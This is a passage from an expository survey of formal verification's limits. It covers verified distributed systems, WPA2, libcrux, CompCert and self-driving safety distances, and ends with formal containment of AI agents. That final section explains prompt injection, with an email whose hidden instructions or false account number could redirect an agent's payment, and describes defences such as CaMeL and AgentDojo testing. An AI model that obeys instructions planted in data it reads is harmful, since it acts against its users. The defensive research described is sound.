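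Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) later found major uncertainties about whether such a defence would work or survive. OTA thought the defence's survival would depend heavily on a continuing contest between American and Soviet weapons and countermeasures. This supports Parnas's second premise, since a specification would have to change with each Soviet response. OTA also found a significant probability that software problems would cause a catastrophic failure. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* listed this finding among critics' "incorrect assertions".

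The United States never built the system, so nobody found out who was right. A smaller missile defence provides some evidence. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have intercepted it did not fire because its radar failed to track the missile. MacKenzie recounts that investigators suspected an error of 0.0001% in the way the software represented time. Engineers had found the error before the attack, but the corrected software arrived the day after it.

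Patriot's engineers could learn from one attack before the next, a chance that SDI's engineers might never have had. But a proof could have caught Patriot's mistake, because the correct time has an exact definition. Better provers would have removed many such errors from SDI's software too, but they could not have given it a *closed world* or a *stable specification*, the two conditions it most clearly lacked. SDI also had no *safe fallback state*, since a defence that holds its fire when in doubt lets the missiles through.

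## Verified software in which bugs were still found

VIPER's sellers advertised a proof that nobody had finished. People also found bugs in products with much more complete proofs. Nearly all of these bugs were in the specification, in the tools that check proofs, or in unproved code that the proved code relies on.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages. Many keep a copy of the data on every computer, so that the service survives when one crashes. The copies have to stay consistent even if messages arrive late, arrive twice or get lost, and the protocols that achieve this are notoriously hard to program.

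*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code, running tests, and disturbing the programs' network traffic and disk operations. They found 16 bugs, most of them in the shim layer, the code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system.

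| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer | 11 | Chapar's servers applied the same update twice |

Chapar stores values under names and is supposed to provide causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Fonseca and colleagues found a bug that violated this guarantee with three clients, each using a different server.

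1. Client A sets "key" to "NA" and then changes it to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and responds by setting "key-effect" to "Reply".
3. The servers send each other these updates. The network delivers A's first update, "NA", a second time to client C's server.
4. That server checks that it has already applied every update that "NA" depends on. It has, so it applies "NA" again and overwrites "Request".
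5. Client C reads "Reply" and then "NA". C can see the answer but not the question.

Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can drop, duplicate or reorder packets. The developers answered, correctly, that causal consistency holds whenever the communication properties in their model hold. But in Jackson's terms, the environment assumption E was false. Unlike railway engineers, who cannot choose how drivers behave, Chapar's developers could have made E true, for example by replacing UDP.

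Other shim-layer bugs came from similar assumptions. Verdi's server was written as if each request would arrive in one piece, and it erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. One crash happened in code that a tool had generated from verified code. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another server ran out of stack memory while listing the missed requests. The proof did not cover memory use, which Airbus checks with a separate tool.

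Neither specification bug made the running servers misbehave, but both could have let a faulty version pass verification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the code that recognises repeated requests, and the altered program still verified. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this omission and did not consider it a bug, but they added a comment to the source code documenting it. An application that counts requests could still get the wrong total if it relied on the specification alone.

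The most serious tool failure resulted from two mistakes. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed as soon as it started. The verifier then reported no errors in one message and the prover's crash in another. The build tool read only the first message, so it accepted every program, including programs with false assertions.

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in the distributed protocols of the three verified prototypes and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, where 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols and every system had at least one protocol bug. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems had far more features and users. About 390 of the 555 bugs were in storage and management tools, and the prototypes had little of either. Three prototypes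 are a small sample, but finding no protocol bugs in eight months of searching is reasonable evidence that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

Fonseca and colleagues explain this result by redundancy. One programming mistake is enough to break unverified code, but verified code can violate a proved property only if the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that happens to hide the programming mistake.

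### The missing step in WPA2

A repeated message also exposed a gap in a proof about Wi-Fi. WPA2 is a security protocol that became standard on Wi-Fi networks in the 2000s. When a device joins a WPA2 network, the device and the access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to confirm that both know a shared secret and to agree on a new session key. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), Changhua He, John Mitchell and co-authors proved that the session key stays secret and that each side is talking to the party it expects.

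In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, showed that an attacker within radio range could still decrypt some of the traffic. They pointed out that their attack didn't contradict the proof, because the key stayed secret and both sides were who they claimed to be.

The weakness was in how devices used the key. A device encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which it computes from the session key and a packet counter. It must never use the same counter value twice with the same key. Suppose it encrypts messages p₁ and p₂ with the same stream k. Writing ⊕ for the operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, an eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted messages gets

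(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

The stream has cancelled out, so anyone who can guess one message can read the other without knowing the key.

A device begins using (installs) the session key after receiving the third handshake message. Messages can get lost, so the access point may resend this one. When it did, many devices installed the same key again and reset the counter, so later packets reused counter values.

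The 2005 proof covered how the two sides agree on a key, but not when or how often a device installs it. If the model had included the counter, a natural invariant to prove would have been "no counter value is used twice with the same key". Installing the key does not preserve that invariant, so the attempt to prove it would have failed and revealed the problem.

Manufacturers fixed the flaw by stopping devices from reinstalling a key that is already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a formal model detailed enough to reproduce the attack, and proved that the patched protocol prevents it. So the tools could handle the missing step once somebody thought to include it in the model.

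### The libcrux dispute

A 2026 dispute about libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust, concerns how much of the library the proofs covered and whether users had been told. Both sides agree that proof is useful. Cryspen, which developed libcrux, moved this work to a new company in June (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026) and later renamed itself pereq.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which carries out cryptographic audits, so he, like libcrux's developers, has a commercial interest in what people think of verified code.

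In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. The fault was in unverified code. On processors that lacked a particular instruction, the library used a substitute function that passed on the wrong arguments. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) reports that the company fixed the fault without announcing it, and that an outsider filed the only security advisory.

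Another fault affected libcrux's code for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Software that checks a signature must reject it if any number in one part is too large. With one choice of settings, the numbers must stay below 130,994. The code set the limit at 262,066, but the format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) notes that honest signers never exceed the correct limit, but a malicious one could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. Developers had verified 27 modules of the ML-DSA code, mostly arithmetic and encoding, but not the top-level code for signing, checking signatures and generating keys.

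### Mistakes inside the claimed boundary

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan argues that, over a decade of projects, bugs appeared in platform-specific code and wrappers while large verified components stayed free of them. Bhargavan also concedes that only part of libcrux was verified, and admits introducing the fault in the substitute function. By Bhargavan's account, the team also twice found mistakes in the specifications of HACL*, an older verified library, and had to change the code as well as the proofs. This weakens the claim about bug-free components, because it suggests that the code had matched a wrong specification.

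Bhargavan added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* responded by describing three mistakes in the specification and proofs of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys. One was a rounding error in the step that expands compressed numbers. To expand a number y of d bits, ML-KEM calculates 3,329 × y / 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually do this by adding half the divisor to the numerator, dividing, and dropping the remainder. Half the divisor here is 2^(d−1), but the specification always added 1,664, which is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329.

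For d = 4 and y = 1, the correct result is (3,329 + 8) / 16, which rounds down to 208. The specification gave (3,329 + 1,664) / 16, which rounds down to 312.

The running code correctly gave 208. It also correctly applied a mathematical transformation during encryption that the specification left out. The third mistake was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

The code and the definition give different answers here, so an attempt to prove that they agree would have failed and exposed the mistake, although Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. Nobody noticed the mistake because the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. For example, it skipped "slow" modules by default, including the one with the false lemma, which the documentation listed as fully verified.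 Bhargavan writes that developers can merge a change to the repository only after all the code has been reverified, but Symbolic Software found no automated run with the setting that would have checked the slow modules.

A fourth mistake, in the ML-DSA proofs, was a definition of multiplication that ignored the second number and squared the first. The prover had no access to this definition and instead used a set of unproved rules, such as the rule that multiplying by a power of two shifts the bits to the left. For 3 × 4, the rule gives 12 and the definition gives 9. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof about this version of the code, which is for modern Intel and AMD processors, has a false foundation, but a proof that uses only the rules still holds if the rules are true of ordinary multiplication, which is what the processors perform. The danger is that a later proof could use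 both the rules and the definition, derive 12 = 9, and from that contradiction prove anything.

None of the four mistakes made the running code give a wrong result, so they do not refute Bhargavan's statement if "code" means the program that runs. But they undermine the idea that the code was correct because of the proof.

The developers have fixed many of the faults in running code. The GitHub Advisory Database (2026) credits Kobeissi with first reporting two bugs that the developers fixed in February, and GitLab lists an integer overflow in hpke-rs as fixed in version 0.6.0. RustSec's *Incorrect Check of Signer Response Norm During Verification* (2026) confirms that the signature check has been fixed. Symbolic Software's March update does not mention a fix for the definition of multiplication.

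A later RustSec advisory (2026) describes another fault in how libcrux checks ML-DSA signatures, this time in the version for Intel and AMD processors. The fault could make libcrux accept an invalid signature. If the developers had counted the faulty function as verified, this fault would be a stronger counterexample to Bhargavan's statement than any of Kobeissi's four.

### CompCert under random testing

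The studies above looked for bugs mainly in verified products, so they cannot show how much the proofs helped. In an earlier study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran the same tests on a verified C compiler and its unverified competitors. They wrote a program called Csmith that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether the results differed. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning.

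CompCert comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should, but Csmith found six bugs that made it produce wrong code. All six were in the unverified front end, which reads the C program. One affected the expression "-1 <= (1 && x)". The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the result should be 1 (true). CompCert compared the numbers as if neither could be negative, which turns −1 into a very large number, and returned 0.

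Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce invalid instructions, but the next tool in the chain rejected them, so no faulty program resulted.

Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to test CompCert with Csmith and found no wrong-code bugs in the part that optimises programs. They had designed Csmith mainly to test optimisation, and it found optimisation bugs in all the other compilers they tested. CompCert's developer later extended the proof to some of the front-end conversions that had gone wrong. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

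John Regehr, who co-wrote the study, later ran two million more random programs through newer versions of CompCert and GCC, a widely used unverified compiler. He found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert and only one in GCC. But GCC was running with its optimisations off, and Regehr expected it to get a few programs wrong with them on.

Xavier Leroy, CompCert's creator, said in a comment on Regehr's post that Csmith had also found cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error. These cases don't contradict the proof, which covers only programs that CompCert finishes compiling. CompCert has a *safe fallback state* because it can stop without compiling the program.

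The same Csmith tests found many bugs in unverified optimisers and none in the verified one, which is the best evidence here that proof prevents bugs. But in 2011 Csmith did not generate programs with strings, floating-point numbers or function pointers, so the result doesn't cover how those features are compiled.

### Testing and describing the boundary

Proof leaves engineers with a smaller area to test. In the three distributed systems, the code at the boundary was typically a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the boundary alone, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Some of these tests disable parts of the program and run the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification probably leaves something out.

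Engineers can also move the boundary by extending the proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues extended their Signal proofs down to machine code, as seL4's developers had done, but the proofs still depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor descriptions. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library written entirely by AI, contains verified assembly code for six processor families. This removes the need for unverified substitutes like the one in libcrux, but a mistake in a processor description, like CompCert's PowerPC mistake, could still invalidate a proof.

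Errors can also enter when a program is translated into the prover's language, as Cryspen's tool hax does for Rust. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five insecure programs that compiled, passed their tests and went through hax without a warning. These were deliberate attacks rather than bugs in a product, but they show that even *defined semantics* can fail if the proof is about a translation that differs from the program.

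Chapar and WPA2 lacked a *closed world*, because their models left out events that could affect the result. Libcrux had a *stable specification*, since ML-KEM and ML-DSA are published standards, but people still made mistakes translating the standards into logic. *Recoverable cost* may also matter after a proof is written, if developers skip rechecking it to save time. All these risks also apply to verified software that checks an AI agent's actions.

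Users can judge these risks only if developers describe what the proofs do and do not cover. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library as in libcrux, but found that the two projects differed greatly in how they documented their proofs, ran them automatically and explained their coverage. A useful description would list, for each component, the property proved, the specification, the assumptions, and whether a computer has checked the proof for the current version. For WPA2, such a list would have shown that the proof covered the secrecy of the key but not its installation. For libcrux, the build system could generate the list from the checks it had run, so that a skipped proof could not be listed as verified. Cryspen began revising its documentation in the week of Bhargavan's reply.

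## Automated driving and the attempt to define a safe distance

Railway engineers can keep most other traffic off the track, but an automated car shares the road with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and nobody can list everything they might do. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tried to make proof possible by stating what a car may assume about other road users. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls this approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

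### A car that never causes a crash

Nobody can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. On a motorway, it may be surrounded by other cars and have nowhere to go if one swerves into it. It could avoid such positions only by not driving. RSS therefore has the weaker aim of a car that never causes a crash and that compensates for other people's reasonable mistakes when it can.

To define "cause", Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turn this duty into five rules:

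- Don't run into the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

For each kind of road, they then define which situations count as dangerous and how each car must respond. A car that responds as required is not responsible for a crash.

### The minimum following distance

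The simplest case is one car following another along a single lane. The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed u. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, at rate c. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, and until then it may be accelerating at its maximum rate, a. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b.

1. During the response time, the rear car travels vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
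2. A car that brakes at rate b from speed w stops after w²/(2b), so the rear car needs a further (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop.
3. The front car stops after u²/(2c).
4. The gap must cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c).

If the result is negative, d is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 21 metres before it brakes and 60.5 metres while braking. The front car travels 25 metres, so d is 56.5 metres. The table shows how d changes with the other assumptions when the speeds and a stay the same.

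| Response time ρ (s) | Rear car's guaranteed braking b (m/s²) | Front car's hardest braking c (m/s²) | Minimum distance d (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 36.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 61.5 |
| 1 | 4 | no limit | 81.5 |

The last row treats the front car as if it were already standing still.

Suppose the designers assume that b is 6, so the car follows at 36.3 metres, but on a wet road it can brake only at 4. In the worst case, it hits the car in front, which has already stopped, at about 46 km/h.

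### The proof and its limits

While the gap is at least d, the rear car may drive as it likes within its acceleration limit. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking at b or harder within the response time, and keep braking until the gap is at least d again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front.

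Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked this case with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. Their inductive invariant is that if the rear car braked at b and the front car at c, the rear car would stop no further along the road than the front car. They also proved that a crash is possible with any gap shorter than d. They left sideways movement, such as changing lanes, for future work.

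On a busy road, the car applies the RSS rules to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation manageable, because the computer doesn't have to consider every combination of movements. The method works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind it and brake for the one ahead at the same time.

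The derivation of d assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study supported by Intel, showed that the formula can give too short a distance when this assumption is false. If the rear car in the example above brakes at 8 and the front car at 4, the formula gives a distance of only 1.25 metres, because the rear car stops so quickly. But the rear car closes in by 3 metres during its response time and by another 4.5 metres before the two speeds match, so it needs a gap of 7.5 metres. The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, so it misses a collision that happens before then. The paper added a second formula for such cases.

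### What the sensors miss

RSS calculates safe distances from the positions and speeds that the car's sensors report. If the sensors miss a stationary lorry, RSS has no distance to check. As with pedestrians, nobody has a formal specification for recognising a lorry in a camera image, so proof cannot rule out this failure.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three redundant subsystems that use different kinds of sensor. Each classifies the situation as dangerous or safe, and the car follows the majority. Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability p in an hour of driving, and any two miss it together with probability at most kp². There are three pairs, so the majority misses a danger with probability at most 3kp². False alarms are also dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Applying the same bound to them doubles the total to 6kp².

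If the subsystems fail independently, k is 1, and with p at one in 100,000, the bound is 0.6 in a billion, which meets the target of one dangerous error per billion hours. Engineers could test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that k is low. If all three subsystems fail in the same situations, k is 100,000 and the vote gives no benefit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have good physical reasons to expect a low value. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, for example, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but rarely cameras. But 100,000 hours of data would probably contain no joint failures whether k was 1 or 1,000, so the tests that check each subsystem cannot confirm that they fail independently.

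Decision-making may be a greater risk than perception. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulated hazards at road junctions and found that accidents depended mostly on how often the car made a bad decision after detecting a hazard correctly. However, the simulation assumed that perception failures were rare, so it cannot show that they are.

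### Who decides what is reasonable

RSS also needs assumptions about road users the car cannot see. When a driver pulls out beside a building, a car hidden behind it could be approaching at any speed. A driver who allowed for every possible speed would never pull out, so RSS lets the car assume a maximum speed for hidden traffic. In a residential street, it might assume that a standing pedestrian accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows to a stop at the same rate. Under that assumption, the car has to stay only 50 centimetres away.

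Under these assumptions, a crash can occur for which nobody in the collision is responsible under RSS. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The car behind may be unable to stop or swerve in time. It was relying on the front car to keep a safe distance from whatever was ahead, as RSS allows. The front car broke that rule but was not in the crash.

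*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Mobileye acknowledges that people can disagree about whether a car should give way at a junction, and that driving slowly enough to stop for any child who might run out from between parked cars would block traffic. It wants regulators to define "reasonable risk". This division of responsibility is sensible, but it means the proof starts only after someone has settled the hardest part of the specification.

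Road conditions make the choice harder. Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with different braking abilities. The results ranged from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, with the longest for a rear car on ice behind a front car with excellent grip. Both extremes could occur on the same road if the front car's tyres are on a cleared track and the rear car's are on ice. If designers always assumed the worst case, nobody would want to use the car.

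Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the conditions into many small sets, such as "flat and dry" or "steep with patches of ice", and proving a safe distance for each. The car would estimate which set applies from evidence such as the temperature, or a ball rolling into the street. This allows shorter distances on good roads. But the proof for a dry road doesn't apply if the car has failed to detect ice, so safety still depends on an estimate that could be wrong.

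### The cost of caution

Long gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,170 cars per hour with gaps of 56.5 metres and about 1,740 with gaps of 36.3 metres. Human drivers often follow more closely than RSS would permit, and they may move into the gap that an automated car leaves.

A car that obeys RSS can also be uncomfortable to ride in. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which proposes a competing design, tested how several systems handled faults. The RSS system could not keep driving in either of the two tests where an object stayed in front of it, and when it intervened it braked at 8 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

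Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, reply that a car can brake gently if it starts early. Ordinary emergency braking systems wait until a collision is at most about two seconds away at the current speeds, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second behind one travelling at 9.99 would get within about 2 centimetres before the system reacted. Their alternative begins braking softly as soon as the gap is too short. They estimate that it could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, compared with 64% for existing systems. The 64% comes from a study of crashes with injuries, while the 99% is Mobileye's own forecast and assumes that sensors and other equipment fail in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations.

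Automated cars may also respond faster and brake better than human drivers. In the table, a response time of 0.5 seconds and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² reduce the gap to 22 metres, enough for about 2,670 cars per hour. Much of the reduction in traffic flow therefore depends on the response time and braking assumed. The shorter gap is safe only if the brakes and sensors always perform that well.

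### IEEE 2846

The engineering organisation IEEE published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. It lists what a safety model must assume about other road users in common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For example, the model must include a limit on how hard the car in front can brake. The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

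IEEE's overview of the standard gives these limits as symbols, not numbers. The working group found only two precedents in regulation. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. That figure applies to the automated car's own braking, but the working group took it as a guide to what is foreseeable. Setting c in the table to 10 m/s² gives a distance of 61.5 metres, and setting it to 5 m/s² gives 41.5 metres.

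IEEE's working group page also lists IEEE 3321-2024, which gives guidance on finding suitable values, and an amendment to the original standard, 2846a-2025, which was awaiting publication. IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. It also does not set pass or fail criteria for particular situations. A company can therefore follow IEEE 2846 and still choose values that make its cars unsafe.

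### What crash statistics can show

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS partly because they thought statistics could never provide enough evidence that an automated car was safe. They argued that society would expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal crash per million hours in the United States. Demonstrating this would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, of driving, and any change to the software would mean starting again.

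A more modest claim needs far less driving. To be 95% confident that its cars have fatal crashes no more often than human drivers do, an operator needs about three million hours, or 90 million miles, of driving without a fatal crash. A large fleet can drive that far. Minor crashes are more common, so differences in their rate can be detected sooner, but a system that avoids minor crashes may still fail in the rare situations that kill people. The crash rate also depends on where the cars drive, since crash-free miles are easier to accumulate on empty roads.

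Mobileye now relies on both kinds of evidence. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the whole system to fail no more often than human drivers do, a much lower bar than the 2017 target of a thousandfold improvement. It also requires that the system pose no unreasonable risk, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (Driving Vision News) gives failing to handle a baby lying on the road as an example of an unreasonable risk, and two tyres going flat at once as an example of a reasonable one.

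Mobileye measures perception by the average time between failures, and uses RSS to aim for zero crashes caused by bad driving decisions. So even the company that invented RSS uses proof for only one part of its safety case, and relies on measurement for perception and for the system as a whole. Operators that do not use RSS or something like it can prove even less, and must depend more on statistics, simulation and tests of particular scenarios. In June 2026 Mobileye announced plans for its own robotaxi business, which should eventually show how often cars designed this way crash.

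### Conditions met by assumption

RSS assumes its *closed world*. Railway engineers can enforce some of their assumptions, but nothing prevents the car in front from stopping faster than c. Koopman and colleagues mention a boulder falling in front of that car. The *specification* has a stable form, but its numbers are disputed. RSS has *tractable state* because it treats other vehicles one at a time, and *defined semantics* because it relies on the physics of motion, but neither extends to perception.

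*Complete mediation* is achievable inside the car. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an arrangement like the run-time assurance proposed for aircraft, in which a monitor switches control to a proved controller when the RSS condition fails. Every command can pass through the monitor, but the monitor still depends on the sensors being accurate.

Braking gives the car a *safe fallback* in most situations, though not on ice or when another car is close behind. The *cost* of the proof is easy to recover because the same few lines of algebra apply to every car. Most of the expense is in gathering evidence that the assumptions are true on real roads.

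## AI agents whose actions are checked against formal rules

A language model produces only text, which has no effect until a program acts on it. The software around an AI agent can therefore block an action before it happens, whereas an automated car can only predict what other drivers will do. Most attempts to give agents formal guarantees aim to prove that this software refuses certain actions whatever text the model produces, and they prove nothing about the model itself. The seL4 kernel confines untrusted programs in a similar way.

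### A proof about PocketFlow

An agent framework is the program that turns a model's text into actions, carries them out and returns the results to the model. PocketFlow is a very small framework of about 100 lines. A developer lays out an agent as a graph of nodes, each with one job, and the action that a node returns determines which node runs next. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney prove three properties of the loop that runs these nodes:

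- The agent reads files only inside a chosen folder, the workspace.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The Dafny code represents the language model as a procedure with no body and specifies only that it returns one of four kinds of action. The proof therefore has to hold for every value the procedure could return, whether the model is helpful, confused or hostile.

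As with the railway junction, the proof uses an inductive invariant: every file read so far was in the workspace, every tool called was on the list, and the step count is within the limit. Suppose the workspace is the folder "work". If the model requests a file in that folder, the loop reads it and the invariant still holds. If the model requests a file in the folder "private", the loop produces an event with no effect, so the record of files doesn't change and the invariant still holds.

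A refinement theorem with four premises connects two descriptions of the framework. The abstract description specifies what may cross the boundary between the agent and the outside world, and the operational one describes how the loop works. In both, each step takes an action from the model and produces an event, such as "file read" or "nothing happened".

1. Every step of the abstract description obeys the policy, whatever actions the model returns.
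2. The two descriptions start in matching states.
3. If their states match and the operational description takes a step, the abstract one can take a step for the same action, with a matching event, and end in a matching state.
4. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the operational step that matches it.

For any sequence of actions, the two descriptions match at the start by premise 2, and premise 3 keeps them matching at every step. The abstract steps obey the policy by premise 1, and premise 4 extends this to the operational steps. The loop, as described, therefore obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check the proof for each path through the graph.

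The theorem is about events in a description. To apply it to a real computer, Moon and Varshney assume that every external effect available to the agent passes through the interface and appears in the description as an event. They call this assumption effect exclusivity, and the Dafny proof does not guarantee it. seL4 can rely on memory hardware to keep programs behind its interface, but PocketFlow runs as Python code on an ordinary operating system. Moon and Varshney recommend running it inside a sandbox to limit the damage if something below the framework fails. They also assume that Dafny translates the verified code into Python correctly. When they tested the translated code with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted ones, but this does not prove that the translation is correct.

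The guarantee is also only as strong as the policy. PocketFlow's tool policy checks whether a tool is on the list of allowed tools. If an email tool is on the list, the agent can still send a false or insulting email, because no rule about types of action can require an email to be truthful. If the list includes a tool that runs any command, the theorem still holds but rules out very little.

Language models wrote the specification and the proof. A model that sees the code might write a specification that merely redescribes it, so Moon and Varshney normally hid the code from the model that wrote the safety property. They also ran the process without this barrier on a second agent, which retrieves documents. Their template had a list for tool calls but none for documents, and the model left the tool list empty throughout. The property "every tool called is on the approved list" was then true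 because there were no calls to check. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic tests of its quality. IronFleet's specification had a similar weakness. Moon and Varshney propose an extra test that each list can contain something.

The researchers believe this is the first such verification of an agent framework. It covers two small agents and four kinds of action. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for the larger frameworks companies use, which may have dozens of kinds of action.

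### Tracking where data came from

PocketFlow's rules cover an agent's actions but not the reasons for them, which often matter. For example, forwarding an email is right if the user asked for it but wrong if the request came from the email itself. Security researchers call the second case prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it should treat only as data.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses prompt injection by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on the problem. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two language models, one of which never sees untrusted text.

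1. A planning model reads the request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the email, a second model reads the text and returns the two values. This quarantined model cannot call any tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
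4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. For payments, the policy might require an account number that came from the user or from saved contacts.

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. The email could still supply a false account number for the payment, but that number is labeled as coming from the email, so the policy blocks the payment.

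The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks, such as banking and travel booking, while some of the data they read contains injected instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences and completed only modestly fewer tasks. A later experiment, in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), found a larger drop in performance. On the banking tasks, switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility, the benchmark's measure of how well an agent does its tasks. One possible reason is that the policy blocks legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones, as it would in the invoice example if the builder were new and the email were the only source for the account number.

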